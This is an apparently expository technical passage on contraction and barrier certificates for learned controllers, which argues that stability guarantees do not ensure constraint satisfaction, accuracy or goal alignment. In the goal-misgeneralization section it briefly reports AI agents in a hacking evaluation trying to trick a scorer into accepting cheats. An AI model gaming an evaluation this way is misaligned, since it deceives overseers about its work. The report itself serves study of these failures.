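for some η above 0 and at most 1. A trajectory that starts with b at zero or above then stays there, so the safe set is forward-invariant. The state may approach the edge, but each step can use up at most a fraction η of the remaining margin. In continuous time, the matching condition is that b never falls faster than some fixed multiple of b, so that at the edge it cannot fall at all.

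For the tanh model with safe set |h| ≤ 1, we can take b(h) = 1 − |h| and η = 1. From any safe state, |0.5 tanh(h)| is at most 0.381, so the next state is also safe if |u| ≤ 0.619. When the input is 0.3 with a disturbance of at most 0.1, this proves safety for every start between −1 and 1, whereas the tube covered only starts from about 0.1 to 1. The barrier proof depends on the state's position relative to the safe set, which contraction does not take into account, and it does not compare two trajectories. The same check fails for the model moved by 10, because with no input the state goes from 0 to about 9.5 in one step.

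A barrier certificate has some of the same difficulties as a contraction certificate that holds only in a region. Its inequality has to be verified at every safe state, not only at samples, and the result applies to a plant only as far as the model of the plant is accurate.

The controller must also be strong enough to satisfy the inequality. Consider a vehicle 1 metre from a wall, moving towards it at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by at most 1 metre per second each second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so no command can prevent a collision, even though it has not hit the wall yet. A valid barrier function must therefore include the speed, for example by requiring that the distance to the wall be at least the stopping distance. Finding such a function for a complicated machine can be as hard as finding a contraction metric.

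### When a barrier and a stability condition conflict

Many controllers use a barrier function as a filter. At each moment, the filter changes a stabilizing controller's proposed command as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition. The changed command may no longer stabilize the system.

Sometimes no command satisfies both conditions. Suppose the cold store must stay at or below 5°C, but someone has entered a set point of 6°C, and the stability condition requires the gap to the set point to shrink at a rate of 1 per hour. At 5°C, the stability condition requires the temperature to rise by at least 1°C per hour, while the barrier condition forbids any rise. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) resolves such conflicts by making the barrier condition strict and allowing the program to relax the stability condition.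 This priority is sensible, but the convergence proof does not cover periods when the program relaxes the stability condition.

A conflict can also arise when the target is safe. Suppose that a robot's controller always proposes a velocity straight towards the target, which is a contracting rule, and that a long flat wall stands between the robot and the target. At the wall, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into it. The remaining part moves the robot along the wall to the point nearest the target, where the filter removes all of the proposed velocity. The robot stops there without hitting the wall or reaching the target. Trajectories that start on the target's side of the wall do reach the target, so the filtered system has at least two resting points and is no longer contracting.

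If the safe set is convex and the program can set the next state directly, the contraction and safety guarantees can hold together. For example, clipping the next state of the tanh model to the range from −1 to 1 keeps |h| ≤ 1 for every input. Clipping never increases the distance between two states, so the model still contracts with α = 0.5 and K = 1. With u = 1, it now settles at 1. However, clipping constrains only the model's internal state, which may not correspond to anything that could spoil the samples.

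For a plant, the contraction and barrier certificates are easiest to combine when the reference trajectory stays well inside the safe set. If the proposed commands satisfy the barrier condition throughout the tube, the filter never changes them, and the contraction proof remains valid for every trajectory in the tube.

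## Why contraction does not make a model accurate

A tube around a predicted trajectory helps keep the cold store below its limit only if the store behaves roughly as predicted. Contraction limits how far small errors can build up while a model runs on its own, but not the error the model makes in a single step, which depends on how well the model's equations match the store.

### From one-step error to simulation error

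The one-step error is the distance between the model's next state and the real system's next state when both start in the same state and receive the same input. The simulation error at step t is the distance between the model's state and the true state after the model has run on its own for t steps.

Suppose the one-step error is at most ε at every state on the true trajectory. Imagine starting a fresh copy of the model from the true state at every step. When each copy starts, the previous one is at most ε away, and the gap between them then shrinks. The first copy is the simulation and the newest is in the true state, so adding up the gaps, as for the faulty thermometer, gives

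simulation error ≤ K ε (1 + α + α² + …) = K ε / (1 − α).

If the simulation starts a distance r from the true state, the bound has an extra term K α^t r, which fades.

Contraction gives the factor K/(1 − α) that turns a bound on the one-step error into a bound on the eventual error. Suppose a model of the store is wrong by at most 0.02°C per one-minute step. With K = 1 and α = 0.9, the eventual error is at most 0.2°C. With K = 3 and α = 0.99, the bound is 6°C, which is too large to be useful for keeping the store below 5°C.

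The error can reach the bound. If the true system is x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t) + 0.01 and the model leaves out the 0.01, the simulation error grows to 0.1 and stays there, because contraction limits the error but does not remove it.

The certificate gives no information about ε, the bound on the model's error, because it does not use measurements of the real system. The contraction inequality also leaves out some parameters that affect ε, such as the biases. Finding ε requires either knowing the system's equations or comparing the model with recordings. The largest error in a set of recordings is a valid ε for those recordings, but other inputs may take the system to states where the model is less accurate.

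The comparison also requires the model's state and the system's state to represent the same quantities, but the state of a network trained only on inputs and outputs usually has no physical meaning. In *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification*, Floren and Swevers (2026) deal with this by inferring a sequence of states from the recorded inputs and outputs, then training a network to reproduce the steps between those states.

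Without contraction, small one-step errors can grow into a large simulation error. If one step of a model can multiply the gap between two states by L, with L above 1, and each step adds an error of at most ε, the simulation error after n steps can be as large as ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1). With L = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,378 after 100 steps. For a contracting model with K = 1 and α = 0.9, the same ε gives an error of at most 0.1, however long the simulation.

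A model with L above 1 can still be contracting. The two-number model whose gap first doubled can multiply a gap by 2.06 in one step, but with K = 4.12 and α = 0.5, its simulation error stays below about 8.2ε.

Floren and Swevers observed the difference between the two kinds of error while training a network on F-16 vibration data. The training loss, which was computed without running the model on its own, fell steadily, but the simulation error soon got worse and fluctuated widely. They suggest that training reduced ε but increased L.

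A milder version of this can happen in a contracting model, because K and α also change during training. If ε falls from 0.02 to 0.01 while α rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the bound with K = 1 rises from 0.2 to 1.

### An observer that finds the true state

An observer estimates a system's state from its inputs and measurements. Revay and colleagues prove that a learned observer's estimate converges to the true state if the observer is both contracting and correct. An observer is correct if, whenever its estimate equals the true state, its next estimate equals the true next state.

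As in the nonlinear separation principle, the true trajectory is one of the observer's trajectories, so all the others converge to it.

For example, suppose the system is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with an exact measurement y(t) = x(t), and the observer computes its next estimate as 0.5 times the old estimate plus 0.7y(t) plus u(t). The observer is contracting with α = 0.5, and it matches the system because 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. Now suppose training produces 0.6 instead of 0.7. The observer is still contracting with α = 0.5, but if a controller holds the true state at 10, its estimate converges to 8 from any starting value.

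When the observer is only approximately correct, the result gives an error bound. Let ρ be the largest one-step error over all the states and inputs the system may encounter. The eventual estimation error is then at most

2 K ρ / (1 − β),

where K comes from P as before and β is the rate for V, the squared distance measured with P. The simulation-error argument gives the slightly smaller bound Kρ/(1 − √β), since √β is the rate for distance. With β = 0.81, the two bounds are about 10.5Kρ and 10Kρ. (The published proof omits a term when it expands V, but the bound is still valid because it follows from the smaller one.)

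Both versions assume no disturbances or sensor noise. The observer takes the measurements as inputs, so noise in them adds an error that depends on the observer's sensitivity.

Revay and colleagues compare this approach with the traditional one, which adds a measurement-based correction to a copy of the system's equations. With a suitable correction, the traditional observer is always correct in the sense above, but making it converge from every starting estimate can be difficult. They point out that their learned observer always converges but may not be exactly correct. Its convergence guarantees only that estimates from different starting points approach each other.

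The bound depends on the largest error over a whole region, while training minimizes the average squared error over samples. An average squared error of one millionth over 100,000 samples still allows an error of 0.32 at one sample, and the error could be larger between samples. Revay and colleagues say that dense data and a loss near zero could establish the error bound, but only with a separate result on how well the observer generalizes.

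They tested the method on the combustion-type equation described earlier, with a state of 51 values along a line. They simulated 100,000 time steps with a randomly varying boundary value, then trained a contracting REN with 51 states and 200 activation functions to predict the next state.

The contraction proof had established that all the observer's estimates would converge to each other. The evidence that they converged to the true state came from the simulation, where the estimate soon matched it. Revay and colleagues do not give a value of ρ for this observer, so the experiment supports its accuracy but does not certify it. The training and test data came from the same equation, so the experiment did not test whether that equation describes a real combustion process.

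### Prediction errors on the F16 benchmark

Models with the same kind of certificate can differ widely in accuracy. The F16 tests that measured sensitivity also measured prediction error on recordings the models had not seen. The table gives the error as a percentage of the size of the recorded output, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100%. In an acyclic REN, a program can compute the activations one after another.

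| Prescribed gain bound γ | Acyclic REN | General REN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| 20 | 25.7% | 26.8% |
| 40 | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| 60 | 18.5% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| none (contraction only) | 16.2% | 16.8% |

All twelve models are contracting, but the largest error is almost twice the smallest. An earlier contracting network, which lacked the REN's connections between activation functions, had an error of 24% without a prescribed gain. Revay and colleagues attribute the REN's improvement over this network to its greater flexibility. A user could not predict from the contraction certificate alone whether a model's error would be 16% or 30%.

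These results are from 2021, so they are weak evidence of how accurate newer methods can be. Barbara and colleagues later repeated the F16 and observer experiments to compare the REN with their faster R2DN design. Both designs were contracting, and neither had a prescribed gain. The R2DN was slightly less accurate on the F16 data and more accurate as an observer.

Floren and Swevers report errors of 9.20%, 12.55% and 13.27% for the three accelerometers with a nonlinear model that they did not constrain to be contracting. They also used a different vibration signal, averaged eight repetitions of it, and filtered out frequencies above 15 Hz, so their results do not show that dropping the constraint reduced the error from 16% to 12%. They warn that such differences in processing limit comparisons with earlier work.

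A more useful comparison is with a linear model from the same study, which had errors of 11.59%, 19.40% and 20.59% on the same test data. Their method starts from a stable linear model, which is contracting, so here the model with the guarantee was less accurate, probably because it was linear. Noël and Schoukens (2017), in *F-16 aircraft benchmark based on ground vibration test data*, describe friction and small gaps where dummy payloads were mounted on the wing tips, and they expected these mountings to be the main source of nonlinear behaviour. A model has to learn such effects from data, whether or not it is contracting.

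A prescribed gain bound does not determine accuracy either. *LipSSM* (2026) compares a state-space model with LipKernel, a convolutional network that computes each output from a limited window of recent inputs. Both had a prescribed incremental gain bound of 10. The three systems they were meant to reproduce required bounds of at least 1.1, 2 and 10, because past inputs affected the outputs of some systems for longer than others. The state-space model had the lower error on all three, with about as many parameters or fewer.

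### A system with two outcomes

For some systems, any contracting model must make a large error. Suppose the true system is the earlier example h(t+1) = 2 tanh(h(t)), which settles at 1.915 or −1.915 depending on the sign of its starting state. A contracting model with no input sends every trajectory to the same state p. The two correct states are 3.83 apart, so p must be at least 1.915 away from one of them, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the network.

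The value of p depends on the training data. If half the recordings start on each side of zero and training minimizes the squared long-run error, the best choice is p = 0, which is wrong by 1.915 in both cases. The true system never settles at zero unless it starts exactly there. If 90% of the recordings start on the positive side, the best choice is p = 1.532. The error is then 0.383 for positive starts but 3.447 for negative ones, so a model can have a low average error and still be far off on the rarer outcome.

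One-step tests may not reveal that a contracting model is inaccurate. The model h(t+1) = 0.99 h(t) is contracting with α = 0.99 and K = 1. If the system has settled at 1.915, the model's one-step error is only 0.019, or 1%. When the model runs on its own from there, its prediction slowly decays toward zero and the error grows toward 1.915. The simulation-error bound gives the same value, 0.01915/0.01 = 1.915.

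The condition "with no input" is necessary. If the model receives a measurement y(t) = h(t) at every step, it can compute its next state as 2 tanh(y(t)). This model is exact, and it is contracting with α = 0 because its next state does not depend on its old one. The measurements show which side of zero the system is on. If the model's own predictions replace the measurements, the model becomes the original system, which is not contracting.

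A designer can also record the starting side as a constant input of 1 or −1 and let the model settle in a different place for each. The contraction inequality then no longer applies to the two trajectories, because their inputs differ. Alternatively, the designer can weaken the guarantee. Revay and colleagues note that the rate in their formula can be set above 1, which allows trajectories to separate but limits how fast.

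Choosing a contracting model therefore means assuming that, for known inputs, the effect of the real system's initial state fades over time. This is plausible for the temperature of a room but false for a mechanical latch that stays open or closed until someone moves it.

### Predictions far from the data

If the inputs to a REN stay within fixed limits, so do its states. This prevents a simulation from diverging, but its predictions can still be wrong.

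Suppose the true system is x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t), and all the training inputs lie between −1 and 1. A model that uses the same equation but clips its input to this range fits the data perfectly. It is also contracting, with α = 0.5 and K = 1. With a constant input of 10, the model settles at 2 and the true system at 20. A user may believe the prediction of 2 because it lies within the range of the training data, whereas a prediction of a million from an unstable model would be easier to recognize as wrong.

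Results on the Silverbox benchmark show how much less accurate a model can be outside its training range. The Silverbox is an electronic circuit that imitates a mass on a spring whose force includes a cubic term. In one test, the input gradually grows stronger than any in the training data. Floren and Swevers report that their neural model had an average error of 1.13 millivolts over the whole test, but 0.31 millivolts excluding the part beyond the training range. Another neural method, SUBNET, had errors of 1.40 and 0.32 millivolts.

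An older polynomial method had an error of only 0.26 over the whole test. Floren and Swevers attribute this to its third-degree polynomials, which match the form of the cubic spring. A contraction constraint would not have given the neural models any information about how the spring behaves under larger forces.

Manchester and colleagues make a similar distinction in their tutorial. They write that one hopes the data are representative and the model will be accurate, while the constraints help to ensure that the model is well behaved "whatever the case".

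### Runs that agree with each other

Weather forecasters run a model from several slightly different initial states and treat a wide spread in the results as a sign of uncertainty. The spread is informative because small differences in the weather can grow, and a good model reproduces that growth. In a contracting model, the spread shrinks whether or not the predictions are right.

Suppose we use the model h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) to predict the system with two outcomes. After ten steps, model runs that start between −2 and 2 all lie within 0.004 of each other. By then, the true system has moved close to 1.915 or −1.915 from most of those starts. A user who saw only the model runs might wrongly conclude that the initial state hardly matters and that the forecast of zero is reliable.

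Anyone who knows K and α can calculate a limit on the final spread before comparing the model with any measurements. A REN with random weights would show the same kind of agreement, so the agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Likewise, in the example where the observer's estimates converged to 8 instead of 10, running it from a hundred different guesses would always produce an estimate near 8.

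Comparing separately trained models is a better check, since differences between them can show where the data did not determine the answer. But if all the models are contracting, they share the assumption that the initial state stops mattering. They might all predict zero if they were trained on balanced data from the system with two outcomes.

Testing whether the real system also contracts requires comparing long simulations with recordings that were not used in training. The recordings should start from a wide range of states under the same inputs. If the real trajectories stay apart while the simulated ones merge, the model is wrong about the system, even if its one-step predictions are accurate.

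### When the constraint improves accuracy

If the effect of the initial state does fade in the real system, requiring the same of the model can improve long simulations. Manchester and colleagues note that models with feedback are often unstable even when the system that produced the data is stable. Suppose the true system is x(t+1) = 0.99 x(t) and noisy data give an estimate of 1.01 for the coefficient. The one-step error is only 2% of the state, but after 500 steps starting from 1, the model predicts about 145, while the true value is 0.007. A contraction constraint excludes this model. Even a poor contracting estimate, such as 0.999, predicts 0.61 after 500 steps, and its error eventually shrinks toward zero.

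Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Control-Oriented System Identification* that many models can fit the same training data, and that a property known from physics rules out some of those that would fail on new data. The constrained model may fit the training data slightly worse but is likely to generalize better. They also expect it to need less training data, citing experiments in which networks with built-in physical structure matched or beat unstructured ones with fewer samples. Those experiments support the general argument more than the use of contraction in particular.

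The F16 results offer more direct evidence. The contracting REN with no prescribed gain had a slightly lower test error than an LSTM with about the same number of parameters, so the guarantee did not require giving up accuracy there. The two networks differ in other ways, so the result does not show that contraction caused the lower error. *L2RU* also reports strong results on identification benchmarks for a model with a prescribed limit on its gain.

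Methods other than contraction can also produce good long simulations. Floren and Swevers divided the recordings into shorter intervals and trained the model to simulate each one, while requiring the end of each simulated interval to match the start of the next. This reduced the large simulation error that their first stage of training had left on the F-16 data, but training did not succeed reliably for all random starts or nearby settings.

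A constraint can also be too strict for a stable system, as the F16 errors under tight gain bounds show. A required contraction rate can be too strict in the same way. If a room keeps 99% of its temperature deviation each minute, half remains after 69 minutes. A one-state linear model with a required rate of 0.9 per minute would predict that less than 0.1% remains.

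## Why contraction does not show that a policy pursues the intended goal

A controller can be contracting, keep the cold store below its maximum temperature, use an accurate model and still ruin the samples by freezing them. Whether its policy (the rule that turns observations into commands) serves the store's purpose depends on what training rewarded and what the policy learned from it, and contraction does not constrain either.

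### Goal, objective and behaviour

The intended goal is what the designer wants, here that the samples are still usable when someone takes them out. The training objective is the quantity that training optimizes, such as the average squared distance between the store's temperature and 4°C. The trained policy may bring about something different from both. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "behavioural objective" for the objective that a policy appears to optimize, judging by its actions.

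A policy's goal can differ from the intended one because the formula leaves out something the designer cares about. Even if the formula is right, the policy may learn something that merely coincided with it during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls these problems "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralization", respectively, and points out that both can happen to the same system.

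The contraction inequality has no term for any of this.

### Training for a cost and for its negative

Every parameter vector gives a contracting REN, so the guarantee does not depend on the loss or the training data. If someone reverses the sign of the loss by mistake, training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, but every model it produces is still contracting.

Suppose a policy makes the store's temperature follow x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + b, and training can choose b between −10 and 10. The temperature settles at 2b. Minimizing the squared distance from 4°C gives b = 2. Maximizing that distance gives b = −10, and the store settles at −20°C. Both policies contract with the same constants, α = 0.5 and K = 1.

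Developers of such policies present this independence as an advantage. Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Youla-REN*, write that their stability guarantees "do not rely on the choice of cost function". Barbara and colleagues describe stability as decoupled from the reward function, and they tested this with a cost that did not reward stability. It penalized control effort, heavily above a threshold, so doing nothing would have minimized the cost but left the plant unstable. The trained policy achieved a much lower cost than the base controller, and the loop remained stable.

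So the guarantee protects against one consequence of a badly chosen cost function, but it can't make up for anything else the cost function omits. If the cold store's cost function covered only electricity, a stable loop might hold the samples at a steady temperature that ruins them.

### A reliable return to the wrong target

Let the model h(t+1) = 0.5 tanh(h(t)) + u(t) describe the cold store together with its controller, where one unit of h represents 8°C. With a constant input u = 0.3, the state settles near 0.55, or 4.4°C. With u = −0.3, it settles near −0.55, or −4.4°C. In both cases, α = 0.5 and K = 1.

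Suppose the designer wanted 4.4°C and training produced a controller that supplies an input of −0.3. The store never exceeds its 5°C limit, so it satisfies the safety constraint, but the samples freeze. A technician notices and warms the store by 8°C, which shifts the state by 1. After five steps, at most 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, of that shift can remain. The first row below shows the result. In the second row, the technician changes the input to 0.3 instead of warming the store.

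| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store warmed once by 8°C | 3.6°C | −0.7°C | −2.8°C | −3.7°C | −4.1°C | −4.3°C |
| Input changed to 0.3 | −4.4°C | 0.4°C | 2.6°C | 3.7°C | 4.1°C | 4.3°C |

Contraction returns the store to its target after a disturbance, so if the target is bad, it undoes a technician's temporary correction just as it would undo the effect of an open door. A correction lasts only if it changes what determines the target, which can be a continuing input or the policy's parameters. Changing the training objective has no effect until further training changes the parameters. After a lasting change, contraction helps, because the store approaches the new target as quickly as it returned to the old one.

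A tight limit on incremental gain can weaken the effect of corrections made through an input. If the gain from the set point to the temperature is at most 0.1, raising the set point by 8°C raises the temperature by no more than about 0.8°C in the long run. For controllers that must follow a reference signal, Wang and Manchester suggest a small limit on the gain from the plant's feedback, where a high gain could destabilize the loop, and a much larger limit on the gain from the reference.

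### Instructions given once

Contraction also erases the effect of past instructions, as it did with the electrical fault in the cold-store example. Suppose an operator tells a recurrent controller once never to cool below 2°C, and the instruction is stored only as a shift in the recurrent state. If α = 0.9, K = 1, and the instruction doesn't change later inputs, at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the shift remains after 50 steps. In exact arithmetic, a large output weight could still amplify what remains, but in practice noise hides it. If the instruction shifted the state by 1 and noise moves the state by 0.01, the remaining shift is smaller than the noise after 44 steps.

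*Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) proves more generally that a feedforward network reading only a limited number of recent inputs can approximate a stable recurrent model. With the constants above, and states never more than 10 apart, the last 88 inputs are enough to reproduce the state to within 0.001, so anything the operator said before then makes almost no difference.

A slower contraction rate lengthens a network's memory but makes recent inputs harder to distinguish. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) studies networks that store a long stream of symbols and shrink their old state by a factor λ at each step. A symbol from k steps ago stands out from the others in proportion to λᵏ√(1 − λ²). Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes a symbol from 50 steps ago stand out about 38 times better, but the newest symbol only about a third as well. *The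 Cost of Long Memory* (2026) derives a related lower bound on forecasting error, which links the accuracy a model can reach on slowly fading signals to its margin of contraction.

A model that stores an instruction in its state indefinitely cannot be contracting. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes how a system with two stable states can hold one bit for as long as necessary while small perturbations still die out. The earlier model h(t+1) = 2 tanh(h(t)) + u(t) can do this. If it rests at −1.915, a one-step input of 1 has no lasting effect, but a one-step input of 3 moves it to the positive side, where it stays.

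A contracting policy does not need to keep instructions in its recurrent state. The program can supply the instruction again at every step, or keep it in outside memory, such as a stored set point that the controller reads each time. Control engineers already work this way. For example, the controllers of Barbara and colleagues accept reference signals as a continuing input. The controller remains contracting for each instruction, and different instructions can lead to different targets. However, the combined system of the controller and a memory that never fades is not contracting, because two different stored values lead to two lasting outcomes.

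Repeating an instruction doesn't ensure that the policy follows it either. Training could set a REN's input weights for the instruction to zero, and the contraction certificate would still hold.

### Two goals that agree in training

A policy can also follow the wrong input. Suppose the cold store's controller receives its own set point r and the set point s of the store next door, and that the two were always equal in the training records. Consider two possible results of training:

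x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.5 r(t)  and  x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.5 s(t).

Suppose one policy holds a cold store at 4°C and another matches the temperature of the neighbouring store, which was also at 4°C throughout training. The two policies behave identically on all the training data and have the same α, K and incremental gain. If someone later turns the neighbouring store into a freezer at −20°C but still wants this one at 4°C, the first policy holds it at 4°C and the second cools it to −20°C.

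This is goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. One of their agents played CoinRun, a video game in which it had to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, even though the reward had been correct throughout. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them everywhere.

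Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can fail to distinguish the true goal from a proxy, a goal that usually calls for the same actions. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of the training levels separate the two goals. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere has an average score at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that gets within 0.01 of the optimum may return it. In one experiment, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. Standard training produced mice that went to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had cheese elsewhere. In another task, standard training avoided the proxy when only 1% of the levels separated the goals.

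To address this, they train on the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that a policy whose worst shortfall is close to the smallest achievable also scores close to the optimum under any mixture of the levels. Practical versions of this method were usually more robust than standard training. But in a task with keys and chests, one of them did worse because it estimated the best possible score badly.

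Later training may not remove a goal that a policy learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them on a second object. They tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. For about 90% of held-out pairs, one score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations that training had never covered. Their preferences for features of the first training object persisted after retraining, even when those features played no part in the second goal. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less. The tasks were small and artificial, but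 the results are a reason to retest a policy after correcting its objective.

None of these studies tested a contraction constraint. The agents in Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. were feedforward networks with no recurrent state, so forgetting an earlier instruction cannot explain their failures. A contraction constraint on a recurrent policy would not have supplied the missing training levels.

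Much larger systems can also depart from their assigned task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes findings by the research groups METR and Redwood Research that OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. Those agents had no contraction guarantee, so they are not evidence about policies that have one.

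### Evidence that does bear on goals

Behavioural tests are most informative in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues wanted to know whether their CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right, so they made the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which is evidence that it was simply moving right.

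Contraction can reduce the number of tests. Since the starting state does not affect where a contracting policy settles, one long run per constant input is enough. A bound on how sensitive the settling state is to the input then covers the inputs between tests. For the tanh model, 21 tests at inputs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 determine the settling state for every constant input in that range to within 0.1. With ten separate inputs, the same spacing would require about 17 trillion tests. The tests do not cover inputs outside the tested range.

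A tester also has to think of a situation in which the goals would lead to different behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that two goals may produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. It also discusses Richens and Everitt's result that any agent that performs well across enough changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. The result takes the agent's goal as given, so even proof that the agent has an accurate internal model would not show which goal it pursues.

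If the task is formally specified, a designer can sometimes prove that the policy performs it. Suppose the task is to bring the store to whatever set point r the operator enters. For each r, the designer checks that a store already at r stays there, whatever the other inputs are. Contraction then implies that the store converges to r from every starting temperature. The policy that follows r passes this check, but the one that follows the neighbour's set point s fails it whenever s differs from r, even though the training data could not distinguish the two.

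The specification is the weak point. "Stay at or below 5°C" is easy to verify but allows the samples to freeze, and there may be no complete formula for "keep the samples usable". The method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues also depends on its specification, because it needs a reliable reward in the levels where the goals differ. They acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases.

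Inspecting the model can work when it is small, as in the tanh example, where anyone who reads the constant −0.3 can calculate where the store will settle. In a large network, it may not be clear which part to read. The CoinRun agent was trained with a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the end wall, where the coin had been in training. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to stop at the wall, but the agent kept going.

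## How stability results come to be read as safety claims

Researchers often describe stability results in terms of safety, although contraction does not prove that a system respects constraints, predicts accurately or pursues the intended goal. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues open their extended paper on contractive robot motions by calling stability guarantees crucial for ensuring that a robot avoids "undesirable or potentially harmful actions". *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) refers to "stability (i.e., safety) certification". *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (Maitan, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "safety certificate" that "detects impending loss of stability".

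These phrases depend on different arguments. Richards and colleagues define safety as a kind of stability. Maitan and colleagues focus on instability because it is a serious hazard for their machine. The guarantee from Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues covers the program that generates a robot's motion, but a harmful action would involve the whole robot.

### Defining safety as stability

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) explicitly define safety "in terms of stability guarantees" and acknowledge that other definitions exist. Their algorithm improves a policy by collecting data from the machine the policy controls, and an experiment could push the machine into a state from which the policy cannot bring it back. They therefore call a state safe if it lies in the policy's region of attraction, a forward-invariant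 set in which every trajectory converges to the goal state.

They find such a region with a Lyapunov function, which assigns zero to the goal state and a positive number to every other state. The region is the set of states where this number is at most some constant c. If one step lowers the number at every state in the set except the goal, no trajectory can leave the set, and every trajectory in it converges to the goal.

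Since part of the machine's behaviour is unknown, a statistical model predicts a range for each next state. The algorithm checks at grid points that the Lyapunov function falls even in the worst case within that range, with a margin for the states in between. The result holds with a chosen probability if the ranges are reliable, the machine and the policy respond smoothly enough, and an initial policy already works near the goal. In simulation, the algorithm improved a neural-network policy for balancing a pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

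For a pendulum in an empty room, this definition covers the main hazard, because falling over means leaving the region of attraction. It is also reasonable for a walking robot that could break itself or injure someone by losing its balance. Unlike contraction, the definition requires a forward-invariant set around a goal the designer chose.

The definition fails if the region of attraction contains unacceptable states. Suppose the controller can recover the pendulum from 30 degrees, but a pane of glass stands at 20 degrees. A trajectory that swings out to 25 degrees and returns is safe by this definition, although the pendulum has broken the glass.

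A designer can avoid this problem by comparing the region with the constraint. In the two-number model where the gap between trajectories first doubled, every trajectory converges to (0, 0) when there is no input. But if the first number must stay between −1.5 and 1.5, the trajectory from (0, 1) violates that limit before converging, because it goes to (2, 0).

The metric found earlier for this model gives the Lyapunov function V = x₁² + 7.2x₂², which falls at every step. Every state with V at most 2.25 has x₁ between −1.5 and 1.5, so trajectories that start in this set always stay within the limit. The starting state (0, 1) is outside the set because its V is 7.2.

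The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) states the same condition. It warns that a stable controller may return a robot to its target after a disturbance but exceed a force or workspace limit on the way. To rule this out, the designer has to find a forward-invariant set within those limits.

Richards and colleagues define safety as Berkenkamp and colleagues do, but they train a neural network to be the Lyapunov function. A simpler function may certify only an ellipse, which can leave out much of a region of attraction with another shape. During training, a state counts as safe if it lies in the region of attraction, so a state on the far side of the glass would count as safe if the pendulum's simulated trajectory from there converged.

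One paper states that its design "always inherently yields a provable safety certificate". However, the network's structure guarantees only that its output is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and free of sudden jumps. Whether the output falls along trajectories depends on training and still has to be checked at a grid of points.

### Treating instability as the only hazard

Instability can damage equipment in the hydraulic system that Maitan and colleagues studied, where a small valve command can produce a large force. They trained a policy on a real piston pressing against a spring. The policy adjusted the gains of a conventional force controller, and a bad choice could make the piston unstable. A filter used a learned contraction metric to correct the valve command when the policy's choice threatened stability. The researchers report that the filter significantly reduced oscillations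 during training.

A stable actuator can still do harm. The spring on the test bench has a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, so a stable controller that holds it compressed by 2 centimetres applies 400 newtons for as long as it runs. That force may be fine for a spring but not for someone's hand. Zhang and colleagues list several other aspects of safety in such tasks, including limits on contact force and on the energy a robot puts into its surroundings.

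Maitan and colleagues recognize part of this distinction. They contrast contraction with barrier functions, and they chose contraction because their controller had to follow a force reference that changed over time.

Their evidence for contraction is also incomplete. They trained the metric on simulated trajectories labelled stable or unstable. Contraction requires small gaps between trajectories to shrink in every direction, but the filter tests only one, in which the force differs from its reference and the other seven state variables match theirs. The system dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = x₂ would pass such a test along x₁, even though gaps in x₂ grow.

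In one experiment, random gains made the piston unstable without the filter but not with it. The researchers report that the certificate was "verified" at 74.75% of time steps before filtering and 37.5% afterwards. For a controller known to be stable, the figures were 0.14% and 0.07%, so "verified" probably refers to steps where the inequality failed. If so, it still failed at 37.5% of steps after filtering, and if "verified" has its usual meaning, it failed at 62.5%. The filter also could not prevent instability when one of the gains exceeded 100, so the researchers restricted the gains during training.

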